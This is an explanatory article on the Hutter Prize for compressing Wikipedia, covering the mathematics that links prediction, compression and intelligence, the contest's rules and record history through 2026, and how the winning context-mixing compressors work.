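# The Hutter Prize and the argument from text compression to intelligent language models

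## How prediction becomes compression, and why theorists tied both to intelligence

The Hutter Prize, a contest open since 2006, pays people to compress a fixed piece of English Wikipedia into a smaller file from which a program can restore every character. Marcus Hutter, the AI researcher who founded and funds it, holds that compressing such text well takes intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. The writer Gwern Branwen and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have used this equivalence to argue that training on prediction can produce general intelligence.

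### What a prediction costs in bits

A lossless compressor, meaning one that lets the user restore the original exactly, has two working parts. A model assigns a probability to each symbol that might come next. A coder then turns those probabilities into bits, giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. The coder faces a hard limit, which Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, credits to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: no code can do better, on average, than to spend on a symbol of probability p

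log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p bits.

Suppose a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time, and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 1, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 6. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is also 6, so the total is the same whether it is calculated word by word or for the whole passage at once. If the model had given the second word a probability of 1/4, the total would have been 5 bits. Doubling the probability of the word that comes next always saves exactly one bit, even if the probability only rises from one in a million to two in a million.

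Codes that use a whole number of bits for each symbol waste space. In Mahoney's example, a string of digits with all ten equally likely should take 3.32 bits per digit, but the best code that gives each digit its own codeword averages 3.4. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the piece for the word that occurs. It then divides that piece in the same way for the second word, and so on. In the example above, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/16, then 1/64. Any number inside the last interval identifies the message, and about six binary digits are enough to specify one.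 The decoder runs the same model, finds which piece contains the number, outputs the corresponding word and repeats. The overhead is a bit or two for the whole file, plus a rounding error that is negligible on ordinary hardware.

So coding is essentially solved, and the difficulty is in the modeling. No model can compress every file well. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so fewer than 0.4% of all possible files can shrink by even one byte. A compressor works only to the extent that its model predicts regularities in the data.

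Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each symbol that actually came next. Delétang and colleagues point out that this is also the ideal compressed length per symbol. Perplexity, the other common score, is 2 raised to the number of bits per symbol. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or piece of a word.) That is 3.7 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 13, as if the model were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. At three to four characters per token, it is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

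A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a particular letter to a file makes the compressed version k bits longer, the compressor can be treated as having given that letter a probability of 2^(−k). In this sense, even gzip, a common file compression program, is a language model, though a poor one.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people as the model to estimate how few bits per character English needs. He picked 100 passages at random, each 15 letters long, from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, and reduced the text to 26 letters and a space. The subject guessed each letter in turn until right, and could use a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, and the first guess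 was right 80 times out of 100.

The list of guess counts contains the whole text in disguise. Shannon imagined handing it to an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order and so could rebuild the passage. It follows that the text carries no more information than the counts do. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy of English (the fewest bits per character that any code can average) is at most

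−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

A lower bound takes more work, because a guess count gives the rank of the right letter and leaves out how sure the subject was. Shannon proved that, for given counts, entropy is lowest if every context leaves some set of letters exactly equally likely and rules out all the rest. That case gives a floor of

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

With a hundred letters of context, the two formulas gave 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character. Letters and spaces drawn at random would take 4.76 bits per character.

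These estimates are less certain than their fame suggests. Both bounds should fall steadily as the context grows, but Shannon's upper bound rose from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, then fell to 1.8 with seven, which he acknowledged was sampling noise. His proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal guesser, though he judged from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to more than offset people's imperfect guessing. The number of people who took part is also unclear. Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, write that Shannon used only his wife. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) infers two subjects, Mary Shannon and his colleague B. M. Oliver, because Shannon thanked both for help with the experiments, but that help need not have included guessing.

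Later experiments with people mostly gave higher estimates than Shannon's. Moradi and colleagues gave the same engineering textbook to eight educated readers and got upper bounds from 1.62 to 2.28 bits, so the result depends on the guesser as well as the language. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which reveals the probabilities they assign, and the estimates for twelve bettors ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) summarizes these experiments and reports by far the largest one, in which 683 people online made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The upper bound was about 1.4 bits for all participants and 1.22 for the thousand best sessions, both extrapolated to unlimited context. When the researchers redrew small samples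 from their data, 90% of the estimates based on 100 sessions, about the size of Shannon's sample, fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and small samples tended to give low estimates.

All of those figures are upper bounds. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* used a computer model as the guesser to estimate where the true entropy should lie between Shannon's two bounds, and put it below 1.0 or 1.1 bits per character. There may be no single true value. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that language models' estimates fall within Shannon's bounds when the models have a hundred characters of context. On ordinary web text, they found that the number of bits needed per character keeps falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

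"About one bit per character" is therefore a fair estimate for a human reader, but only to an order of magnitude, which matters because Gwern's argument later relies on a human benchmark. The 0.6 figure needs particular care because Shannon's data could not rule it out, but nobody has shown a person predicting that well. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter's page for entrants, cites it to suggest that humans might compress the contest's billion-byte file to 75 megabytes. Unlike the contest's file, Shannon's text had no punctuation, capitals or web markup.

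### From the shortest program to the ideal agent

Hutter argues informally for a link between compression and intelligence, using a sentence about markup languages from which he has deleted twelve words. A reader who knows no English can restore one or two by matching patterns. A reader who knows grammar can restore a few more, but one word requires the idea of counting, and the last ones require some knowledge of the subject. The more a reader understands, the more words one can delete without loss.

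The formal case starts from Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, this is the size of the smallest program that prints x and nothing else:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine, p is a program for it, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

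Hutter's standard illustration is a run of a thousand digits that begins 14159. Someone who sees only noise needs 3.32 bits to encode each digit, or about 3,320 bits for the run, and can only guess the next digit. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the run with a short program. The same program also generates digit 1,001, so finding the shorter description makes prediction possible too.

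In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this into a general method of prediction. Nobody knows in advance which program lies behind the data, so Solomonoff induction uses all of them at once and gives shorter ones more weight:

S(x) = Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

The sum runs over every predictor q that one can write as a program, and q(x) is the probability that q gives to the data x. Each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's weight. The guarantee follows in two lines. S(x) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x). Taking logarithms,

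−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

However long the data is, coding it with Solomonoff's mixture never takes more bits than coding it with the best predictor, plus the length of that predictor's program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture uses at most an extra millionth of a bit per character over a billion characters. If the data comes from q, the expected number of extra bits is never negative at any step, and the total stays under ℓ(q), so the mixture's predictions must converge on the true probabilities.

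AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds action. The agent sends an action a, the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, and the cycle repeats. At step k, with m the last step in the plan, AIXI's choice is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the braces name what each operation ranges over, and the last sum takes in every program q that, fed the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. It is easiest to read from the right. The final sum is Solomonoff's weighting, now applied to programs that respond to actions. The bracket adds up the reward along one possible future. Each Σ before it averages over what the environment might send back, and each max assumes the best available action at that later moment. The arg max picks the action that opens the best plan.

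Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked back from this agent to a definition. Informally, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally,

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

with π now standing for the agent and not the number, μ for a computable environment, and V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so as never to exceed 1. Simple environments count for more. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since it earns reward in one environment of some complexity and nothing elsewhere. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

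The argument from compression to intelligence has two steps. The first, from compression to prediction, is a theorem that holds in both directions. The second, from prediction to good action, is also backed by a theorem, but that theorem assumes a reward signal and an exhaustive search through plans. In AIXI's rule, compression accounts for the final factor and decision theory for the rest.

### How well the theory holds up

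K(x) is uncomputable, so a real compressor can only give an upper limit on it. Hutter concedes that even someone who reached the true minimum would never know it. He also points out that if the universe runs on simple computable laws, the shortest program for the contest file might be a few kilobytes that simulate the universe and specify where in it to find Wikipedia. Nobody will ever run such a program, but it shows that the theoretical optimum may be far from a good model of English. Legg's own definition of intelligence has the same difficulty, and Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test can only approximate it.

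K(x) also depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching from one machine to another changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes the second machine imitate the first. That constant becomes negligible as the data grow without limit, but it can matter for a single file, because a machine with Wikipedia built in could print it on a one-bit command. This is why the contest counts the decompression program as well as the compressed file. For agents, Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small among capable agents and simple machines, and say that nobody has found an elegant fix.

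Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with an example from IQ tests. People continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their linking of intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. The objection seems stronger against their definition of intelligence than against Solomonoff's predictor, whose guarantee holds for any computable source, though complicated ones take longer to learn. The definition's extra weight on simple environments is a choice about what should count as intelligence, and no theorem supports it.

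Lastly, a predictor has no goals. A perfect model of recorded chess games gives the odds of each possible next move, including blunders, but it does not try to win unless someone adds that goal. Legg and Hutter were cautious about compression tests for a related reason. They accepted that a program able to compress human dialogue extremely well could pass a Turing test, because it could estimate which replies are probable. But they considered it a fair criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

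### Chollet's rival definition

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of performance at all. A system can buy skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little. What he measures is how efficiently a system acquires new skills:

intelligence = average over tasks of ω · θ · Σ{C} Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)

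Here θ is the level of skill required, ω is the value placed on reaching it, C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course. P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and E is the relevant new information it receives in training. GD, generalisation difficulty, is the share of a working solution that one still has to write, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handled the training cases perfectly. Chollet defines P, E and GD in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so he and Hutter disagree while using the same mathematics.

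He argues that the shortest program that fits the past discards whatever the past did not require, some of which may matter later. Being ready for uncertainty, he writes, is "antagonistic to policy compression". His example starts with two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if x is above 0" fits both. When a third point is added at −0.1 (true), the short rule fails, but a longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds.

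The example shows less than it might seem to. If the third point had been false, the short rule would have predicted it correctly and the nearest-neighbour program would have been wrong. Chollet also warns specifically against compressing a *policy*, which means keeping only the simplest behaviour that used to work. Solomonoff's predictor never settles on one rule. After two points it still gives weight to every rule that fits them, so the surprise at −0.1 adds some bits to its code length and shifts the weights.

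In the FAQ for the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, Hutter claims that sequential compression subsumes few-shot learning, transfer learning and generalisation to unfamiliar data. A program that learns as it reads has to predict each item before seeing it, so its compressed length adds up its prediction errors over the entire learning curve. Learning slowly makes the output longer, and so does memorising without generalising, because the program then predicts each new sentence badly. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also favours learning quickly from data. They deliberately leave computing resources out of it, arguing that if a rat could learn and reason like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain.

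This reply works well for the ideal compressor, which finds every regularity, but it is weaker for real programs working on one public file. A programmer who spends a year studying Wikipedia's quirks can write the resulting rule in a few hundred bytes, and the contest counts only those bytes. In Chollet's formula, the same rule counts as prior knowledge and also lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the system gets little credit for what the programmer learned.

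Chollet's approach can now be tested with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of game-like environments that are new to the system under test. The score depends on how many moves the system needs to solve each one on first contact, compared with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that benchmarks in this family may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Legg and Hutter raised a similar concern about text compression in 2007, noting that a young child knows a good deal about how to deal with the world, but hardly any of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

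## The Hutter Prize: its rules, its records and the programs that won

Jim Bowery first suggested on the newsgroup comp.compression that Wikipedia be used to test compressors, for a planned contest called the C-Prize. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes compression software, took an English Wikipedia dump dated 3 March 2006 and used its first billion bytes for a public ranking of compressors, the Large Text Compression Benchmark. Hutter then offered money for progress on the same text and announced the prize on 6 August 2006. The three men run the prize together.

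### Mahoney's case for the benchmark

Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that a perfect model of text would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Suppose the machine knows P(s), the probability that people would produce any given string s, including a whole conversation. When the judge asks a question q, the machine can work out the probability of each answer a:

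P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

It then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. A person's answers follow the same distribution by definition, so the judge can't tell the two apart. This version assumes that everyone has the same model of language and that the judge uses it both to write replies and to evaluate them. Mahoney thinks that dropping either assumption makes the machine's task easier. A judge who knows that people differ will excuse some odd answers, and a judge who misses odd answers is easier to fool.

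One objection is that people speak and read very well but cannot compress text. Mahoney replies that people lack only the part that is easy for computers. To restore a file, the decoder must reproduce exactly the probabilities that the encoder used, and a brain is too noisy and changeable to do that. People are good at telling likely strings from unlikely ones. They know that a speaker probably said "recognize speech" and not "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound almost alike. This is hard for computers, but once they can do it, the coding is trivial.

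The argument holds for a perfect model of human conversation, but the contest file consists of encyclopedia articles, and no program is close to perfect. The argument also provides no way to tell how much closer a program would be to passing the test if it made the file 1% smaller. Mahoney admitted that he did not know whether the benchmark would lead to AI. He made the narrower prediction that a program would have solved language modelling if it could compress the file as well as a person can predict its text.

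Mahoney chose a gigabyte partly because several rough estimates agreed. At one bit per character, a billion bytes of text compress to a billion bits, which is the memory Turing in 1950 thought a machine would need to pass his test. It is also Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of what a person holds in long-term memory. And someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing and talking gets through about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. Mahoney decided against a larger size because, with text on the scale of Google's index, a program could judge a sentence by counting how often its phrases occur. He thought such a program would be inefficient because it would need far more text than a person does. Developers later trained large language models on far more than a gigabyte of text.

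### What the rules count, and why

Hutter wanted a broad sample of human knowledge, and Wikipedia was the obvious choice. About a quarter of the file is tables, links and XML markup. Hutter replies in the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* that the other three quarters are natural language, which is hard to compress regardless of what surrounds it.

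He also defends the demand for exact restoration, including typing errors. Errors are rare in this text, and every entrant has to encode the same ones. Some may even be informative. A writer who swaps y and z may be using a German keyboard, and a program could learn to connect the swap with the subject of the article. Mahoney adds that a contest for approximate restoration would need human judges and save little space. If there are 1,000 ways to phrase a sentence, ignoring the choice among them saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is a tenth of the total for a sentence of 100 characters at one bit each.

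Counting the decompressor stops entrants from hiding the file inside it. A word list or a set of trained network weights also counts, so it helps only if it saves more bytes than it takes up. Hutter counts the compressor too, which Kolmogorov complexity does not require. He considers finding the regularities at least as important for AI as using them, and wants to discourage entrants from preparing large tables by hand. *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* (Bowery, 2024) gives one winner's total size as 110,793,128 bytes, made up of a 441,463-byte compressor and a 110,351,665-byte self-extracting archive.

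Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* has a less strict rule than the prize. It ranks programs by the size of the archive plus a zipped decompressor, so it lists the same program at 110,351,665 bytes. It offers no prize money and records time and memory only for information, so it can include programs that could never enter the prize. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) describes one such program, a neural-network compressor that needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week.

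Prize entries must run on one ordinary processor core, without a graphics processor (GPU), in less than 10 GB of memory. Hutter gives two time limits, less than 50 hours in the table on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page and 100 hours in the FAQ. The lower limit seems to be the one that applies, because the winning programs from 2021 to 2024 all ran for between 43 and about 50 hours.

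Hutter set these limits partly for fairness. One of the most successful contestants told him that the nearest computer with even 512 MB of memory was a 20-minute bicycle ride away, so most tests used a 5 MB piece of the file. In August 2006 Dmitry Shkarin's program beat the baseline by 1.5% in half an hour, but it failed because it used 1,650 MB of memory, which was over the limit.

He objects to GPUs mainly because they favour methods built from many identical operations in parallel, which puts other ideas at a disadvantage. Bowery makes a similar point in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2024), arguing that advances made on a single general-purpose processor remain useful whatever hardware the industry prefers.

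### How the money works

If L is the old record and S is the new total size, the winner receives

500,000 × (1 − S/L) euros,

as long as the improvement is at least 1%, which earns 5,000 euros. An improvement of 1.59% earned 7,950. Over many small steps these payments add up to roughly 500,000 × ln(first record / latest record). Hutter would therefore pay out the full half million only when the file had shrunk to 1/e of the baseline, or about 43 MB. Reaching 75 MB, the size that corresponds to Shannon's lower estimate for English, would cost him about 223,000 euros.

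The public has 30 days to examine each entry before Hutter pays. Since 2017 entrants have had to release their source code under a free licence. The winners up to that year built on Mahoney's open programs, but their own code is still not public.

Until 2020 the contest used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the dump, and a nominal fund of 50,000 euros. Hutter had started with a small file so that people could take part with home computers, and because many standard compressors crashed on a gigabyte. In February 2020 the fund rose to 500,000 euros and the text became enwik9, the full billion bytes (Bowery, 2020, *Hutter Prize Goes Big*). Hutter also raised the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. By then ordinary computers had improved, and language-processing researchers had had great success training on billions of words. Hutter suspected that human-level compression might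 only be possible on the larger file, which holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an adult does.

Nobody beat the new baseline for almost a year. From January 2021 Hutter made the target 5,000 bytes easier each day, a small enough allowance that nobody could win just by being the first to notice it. Artemiy Margaritov's entry would have qualified without the allowance, but it increased his award. The FAQ lists the award as 8,260 euros and the prize page as 9,000. His 1.13% improvement was worth 5,660 euros and 150 days of the allowance added about 3,260, for a total of about 8,920, so the prize page's figure looks closer.

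### The records

| Date | Entrant | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Award (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| Mar 2006 | Matt Mahoney | paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.47 | baseline |
| Sep 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 | 3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 | 1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 | 1,614 |
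| Nov 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 | 2,085 |
| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| Jul 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 v1.8 | 116,673,681 | 0.93 | baseline |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.92 | 9,000 |
| Jul 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.91 | 5,187 |
| Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.90 | 6,911 |
| Sep 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.89 | 7,950 |
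| Jun 2026 | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 0.88 | 5,050 |
| Jul 2026 | David Freelan | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 0.87 | 5,240 |
| Jul 2026 | Vladimir Ivanov | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 0.80 | 37,300 |

The total for enwik8 fell by about 17% in eleven years, but three fifths of that fall came in the first fourteen months. The total for enwik9 fell by about 5% between July 2019 and September 2024, which is close to 1% a year, the most that Hutter said he realistically expected. Three new records then followed within a month in the summer of 2026. Ivanov's program alone cut the total by 7.5%, the largest single cut in the contest's history, and brought the fall since 2019 to 14%.

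The running total of 29,945 euros on the prize page omits the 7,950 euros that Orav and Knoll won. Awards through 2024 total 37,895 euros, and the 2026 awards raise that to 85,485 euros.

Bits per character on enwik8 and enwik9 are not directly comparable. Knoll's cmix, a program related to most of the recent winners, uses 1.17 bits per character on enwik8 and 0.86 on enwik9. Part of the difference arises because enwik9 gives the program ten times as much text to learn from, though its later articles may also be easier to compress. Hutter notes that compressors have gone well below Shannon's upper estimate. But the files contain XML tags, which Shannon's text lacked and which Mahoney says compress easily, and Shannon's readers had not just read several hundred megabytes in the same style.

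### How context mixing works

Nearly all the winners descend from PAQ, a family of open-source compressors that Mahoney began. PAQ predicts text one bit at a time using context mixing, which combines the predictions of many small models.

Each model predicts the next bit from one kind of context, such as the last three characters, the current word and the word before it, or the cell directly above in a table. When a context comes up again, the model uses the bits that followed it earlier in the file to estimate the probability p that the next bit is a 1. No single kind of context is best everywhere. A long context is very informative, but only if it has occurred before.

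The mixer converts each probability into the logarithm of its odds:

xᵢ = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

A model with no idea gives p = 0.5, so its x is 0 and it has no influence. A confident model gives a large positive or negative number. The mixer multiplies each xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and converts the sum back into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢxᵢ))

Suppose that two models give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 that the next bit is a 1, and that both weights are 1. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Adding their logarithms multiplies the odds, so the combined odds are 6 to 1 and P is 6/7, or about 0.86. This is higher than either model's probability, which is correct if the two models rely on independent evidence. A plain average would give 0.7. The mixture codes a 1 in 0.22 bits, compared with 0.51 for the average, but it needs 2.8 bits to code a 0, compared with 1.7.

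Models often share evidence, however, and then multiplying their odds counts it twice. The mixer learns to allow for this. After each bit, it corrects every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · xᵢ · (y − P)

Here y is the bit that occurred, 1 or 0, and η is a small learning rate. If η is 0.01 and the next bit is 1, the weights in the example rise from 1 to about 1.002 and 1.0006. If the next bit is 0, they fall to about 0.988 and 0.997. The more confident model's weight changes more, rising if the model was right and falling if it was wrong. Over millions of bits, the weights settle at values that suit the text, and they can shift again when the text switches from an article to a table.

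This correction is a step of gradient descent on −log P, the same loss that developers use to train language models, with bits in place of tokens. Bowery points out in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2024) that the winners have "predicted the next token" since 2006, long before it became fashionable. Unlike a language model's weights, the learned weights don't have to be stored, because the decompressor starts with the same initial weights and makes the same correction after decoding each bit. This online learning lets a program that ends up with gigabytes of statistics take up less than half a megabyte itself.

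The drawback is that the program starts with almost no information about the text. On a 152-kilobyte text, cmix uses 1.63 bits per byte, almost twice its average on enwik9.

### From PAQ to fx2-cmix

Knoll's cmix extends this approach by mixing more than 2,000 context models and adding an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The LSTM also learns as it processes the file, and the mixer combines its prediction with the others. In Mahoney's ranking, version 21 compresses enwik9 to 108.2 MB, but it uses 31 GB of memory and takes about 173 hours, far more than the prize allows. Knoll therefore made a smaller version, *cmix-hp*, which compressed the file to 113.7 MB in Mahoney's test, using 6.9 GB of memory and about 53 hours.

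Recent entrants have put much of their effort into fitting as much of cmix as possible within the limits. Because the code is now public, they build on each other's work. Knoll thanks Margaritov for releasing starlit and Orav for suggesting improvements, and he later shared an award with Orav.

Margaritov's main idea in starlit was to reorder the articles. Mahoney had noted in 2006 that their order was largely arbitrary, which makes the file harder to predict. If an article about one chemical element follows another, the models can use recent statistics to predict the names and phrases the two share. The decompressor restores the original order at the end.

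Kumar's fast-cmix relied mainly on speed. Under a fixed time limit, a faster program can run more models or a larger network. Freelan took the same approach in 2026. In *cmix-obias* he reports fifteen optimisations that made the program 76% faster, and he used the time saved to run a larger LSTM. He also added a small network trained in advance. Its stored weights take up 23,002 bytes of the total, which is small compared with the 1.15 million bytes by which the entry beat the previous record.

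For fx-cmix, Orav replaced an older PAQ component with his own model, fxcm. Many of fxcm's new contexts track page layout, such as whether the text is inside brackets, quotation marks, a link, a list, a template or a table column. In *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll list the next version's changes, which include a new article order, faster handling of Wikipedia's markup, changes to the mixers and a component for natural language processing. They also added a step that turns dictionary codes back into words as the program runs.

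Those codes come from a transform that the winners apply before prediction starts. It uses a dictionary to replace common words with short codes, and a second transform simplifies the wiki markup. Together they reduce enwik9 from 1,000 MB to 594 MB. A context of five symbols then covers several words instead of five letters. fxcm compresses the file to about 126 MB with the transforms and about 135 MB without them. That 6.5% gain is larger than the fall in the record from 2019 to 2024.

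### How much of this is modelling language?

Some of the winning programs' compression clearly comes from learning about language. The mixers learn which words tend to follow which, and the LSTM learns patterns that nobody programmed into it. Sorting articles by similarity uses a sort of knowledge about meaning, but the entrant does this before the compressor runs. A person also supplied the facts about English in the dictionary. Contexts for brackets and table columns model Wikipedia's page format. Speed improvements don't model the text, but they free up time for methods that do.

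Hutter expected tuning to matter less than this. He predicted in the FAQ that major progress would come from compressors that learn the rules of language from the data, and that these would do well on other texts too. Mahoney thought entrants would find it easier to write a program that learns than to code knowledge by hand. Every winner does learn mostly from the file, as they expected, but from 2021 to 2024 much of each winner's advantage over the previous one came from closer tuning to this file and time limit.

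In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the entries are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting. He suspects recent ones overfit enwik9 by exploiting quirks that other text does not share, and thinks PAQ8 does not have this problem. One could test this by running the recent winners and PAQ8 on a different billion bytes of Wikipedia, with the articles re-sorted, and measuring how much of the winners' lead remains.

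## Why prize records crept forward while language models advanced

Between July 2019 and September 2024, the Hutter Prize record fell by about 5%. Over roughly the same years, language models went from GPT-2, which could keep a story coherent for a few paragraphs, to systems that pass professional exams. Both kinds of program predict text and learn by reducing the same loss. The difference in pace comes mostly from the contest's rules. Every byte of the stored model counts toward an entry's size, and the program may use only one processor core for about two days. Language models improved mainly by growing larger and by training on more text with more hardware.

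### One file under three sets of rules

Programmers have compressed enwik9, the contest's billion-byte file, under three sets of rules. The prize limits both size and hardware. Mahoney's benchmark counts size but allows any hardware. Research papers on large language models often report only the size of the compressed text and leave out the model's weights. In the table, nncp and tufazip are neural networks that learn from the file itself, while ts_zip and Chinchilla had already learned from other text.

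| Accounting | Program | enwik9 (MB) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size charged, hardware limited | fx2-cmix (2024) | 110.8 | 0.89 |
| | fx2-cmix-T (July 2026) | 100.4 | 0.80 |
| Size charged, hardware free | cmix v21 | 108.2 | 0.87 |
| | nncp v3.2 | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| | tufazip (September 2026) | 105.4 | 0.84 |
| Weights free | ts_zip, 169 million parameters | 135.4 | 1.08 |
| | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | about 83 | 0.66 |

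When Mahoney updated his ranking in March 2026, nncp was first, with a compressed size 3% below the prize record at the time. Tufazip later got 5% below that record. So when a model's weights count toward the compressed size, removing the hardware limits let neural networks beat the prize record by only 3 to 5%.

That lead was gone even before tufazip appeared. In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T, which stayed within the prize's limits, reached a total almost 5% smaller than tufazip's. Tufazip entered the benchmark in second place on 7 September, most likely behind Ivanov's program. Downing reported that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat tufazip's score, none of them relying on a neural network alone.

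### What a stored model has to save

Suppose a compressor carries M extra bytes of model and in return saves s bits on every byte of text. The extra size pays for itself once the text is longer than

N = 8M / s bytes.

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern gives the example of a model that is a terabyte larger but saves 0.01 bits per byte. It would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size.

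The contest fixes N at a billion bytes, so by the same formula each megabyte of stored model must save 0.008 bits per byte of text. A hundred-megabyte model must save 0.8 bits per byte, which is the current record's entire compressed size, so it would fail to beat the record even if it predicted every character perfectly. At two bytes per weight, a model that size has 50 million weights, while the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

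Daniel Burfoot's 2011 *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* proposed judging theories by how far they compress a large database, counting the size of the program, much as the prize does. He wanted the databases to be very large, because a 10 MB model is easy to justify when the data come to 100 GB. The prize at that time used the 100 MB file enwik8, and 10 MB would have been almost two thirds of the record total. Burfoot's argument is an objection to using such a small file more than to counting the program's size, which does little harm when there is enough text.

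Hutter concedes in the Hutter Prize FAQ that counting the decompressor's size rules out many of the leading networks. To address this, he suggests either using a larger body of text or training the network online.

### Networks that learn while they decode

The prize programs' mixers already avoid storing their learned weights, because the decompressor repeats the learning, and a whole neural network can do the same. Compressor and decompressor start from the same fixed or pseudo-random weights, and each trains on a piece of text only after coding or decoding it. The total is

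size of the code + Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | everything before xₜ),

where each p comes from the network as it stood before it had trained on xₜ. A network can end with hundreds of millions of learned weights and add nothing to the total beyond the program that trains it. The cost of its poor early predictions does stay in the sum.

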